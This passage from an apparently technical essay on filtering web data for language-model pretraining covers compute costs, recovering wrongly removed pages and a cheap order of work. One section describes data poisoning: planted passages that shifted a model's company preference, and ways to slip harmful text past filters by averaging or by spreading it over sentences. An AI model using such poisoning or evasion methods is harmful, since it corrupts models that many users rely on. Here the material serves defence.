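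The evidence for this treatment is limited. People annotated only a handful of texts, Llama 3.1 supplied the rest of the training labels, and the researchers do not report training a model on the result. They also found that the language models were very sensitive to any description of violence.

Computing time is the other difficulty. On one graphics processor, their small classifier scored 100,000 samples in 5 minutes, and Llama 3.1 took 205 minutes. At those speeds, the classifier would need about 32,000 processor-hours for the 38.7 billion documents left after Dolma 3's first filters. Llama 3.1 would need about 34,000 to score one billion flagged pages, and rewriting them would take longer because the output is longer. Rewriting only the flagged passage would take less computing time and would not risk introducing errors into the rest of the article.

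### Giving removed pages a second chance

When a page fails, the pipeline could look for an earlier copy that passes. If the article's text is the same in both, using the earlier copy loses only recent comments. If the article has changed, the older copy may contain outdated treatment advice, so it would be better to keep the new article and delete only the comments added since the last crawl. Dolma 3's deduplication rule would need only a small change to keep the most recent copy that passes the filters, but the filters would have to run on every copy first, which takes more compute.

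A second, more careful classifier could check borderline removals. In the earlier example, a 40-word comment that pushes an article over the 0.5 threshold can raise its score to at most 0.517 if the article has 1,000 words, or 0.63 if it has 100. Checking all removals that scored between 0.5 and 0.63 would therefore cover both articles. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, this band would hold about a quarter of all removals. The second classifier needs its own test on benign dialect text labeled by speakers of the dialect. The tweet classifiers that looked more accurate on AAE showed that overall accuracy is not enough.

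Builders can check the rules themselves in a similar way. *CuraWeb* (2026), a pipeline for web data, measured each rule's precision on sample pages that a model annotated and people verified. The rules reached 90% precision and cut 39.1 billion documents to 34.2 billion. If one removal in ten was a mistake, even these tested rules discarded about 490 million good pages. Pages on mathematics, science and code skip the rules and go straight to a model-based filter. Builders could do the same for other kinds of text that the rules often remove by mistake.

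Dropping blocklists that discard a page for any single listed word, as Dodge and colleagues recommend, would also remove the filter that a commenter can most easily trigger. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports that the developers of ELMOD, a German-first model for phones, chose a ratio rule so that isolated swear words would not get a page removed. A developer who drops the blocklist needs another way to catch pornography.

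Loosening quality rules may harm a model less than developers expect. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), researchers trained models on web text that had passed only one of DCLM's basic filters. Each of these filters kept between 28.2% and 50.4% of the text, while the strictest recipe in the study kept 2.1%. The researchers describe pretraining as "surprisingly resilient". Loosening did not always help, though, since at every level of computing power at least two other datasets gave better results than the one that had passed only the repetition filter. The study tested quality filters, so it provides little evidence about the effects of loosening a toxicity filter.

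### Whether looser rules help people who hide harmful text

A rule that keeps more pages can also keep pages in which someone has hidden harmful text. This is a serious objection because even a little planted text can affect a model. Graf and colleagues trained models on data that included planted passages favouring one of two companies. When these passages made up one token in 100,000, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company 63.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% without them. Later instruction training shrank the difference to 2.3 percentage points.

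Scoring comments separately from the article makes it harder to hide abusive ones. A filter that averages scores over a long page lets an abusive comment into the corpus along with the article, whereas a filter that scores the comment alone would remove it. Stripping out all comments would also stop polite propaganda, which a toxicity filter would pass either way.

Cutting only the harmful passages has the same advantage when they can be identified. But someone might evade a sentence filter by spreading dangerous instructions over many harmless-looking sentences, and the sentences left after a partial cut could still help a reader with bad intentions. For dangerous technical knowledge, which calls for more caution than abusive comments, a developer may reasonably accept more false removals and prefer the rule in *Deep Ignorance*, which rejects a document if any chunk scores too high.

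Using an earlier copy of a page adds little risk, because the copy has to pass the same filter as any other page. Dropping word lists that reject a page for a single match also gives up less protection than it seems to, since hateful writing often contains no listed word. A second classifier carries more risk, because it also gives harmful pages near the threshold another chance to pass. Limiting it to pages that failed for their tone is safer.

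The objection applies most strongly to labelling, which leaves the harmful text in the corpus and would not remove a backdoor. Rewriting does somewhat better. Graf's team rewrote planted text the way developers do to make synthetic data. This removed the nonsense and the repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the false claims survived in some form.

### An order of work for a small team

A team that can't afford all of these measures could take them in this order, which puts the cheapest first:

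1. Replace any rule that lets one word remove a page. This takes no new model, and a ratio rule or an existing classifier can take over most of the job.
2. Record the rule and score behind every removal, and compare retention between crawls for a short list of subjects and dialects. With 20 groups instead of 1,000, each needs about 1,600 pages per crawl to detect the fall from 30% to 24%.
3. Take a sample of removed pages that have comments and score them again without the comments. If few of them now pass, comments are costing the corpus little, and the team can stop here until the numbers change.
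4. If many pass, separate comments from articles during extraction, and use earlier copies for pages that still fail.
5. Add a second classifier for borderline removals, then filtering by sentence or token. Rewriting comes last because it costs the most and needs the most checking.
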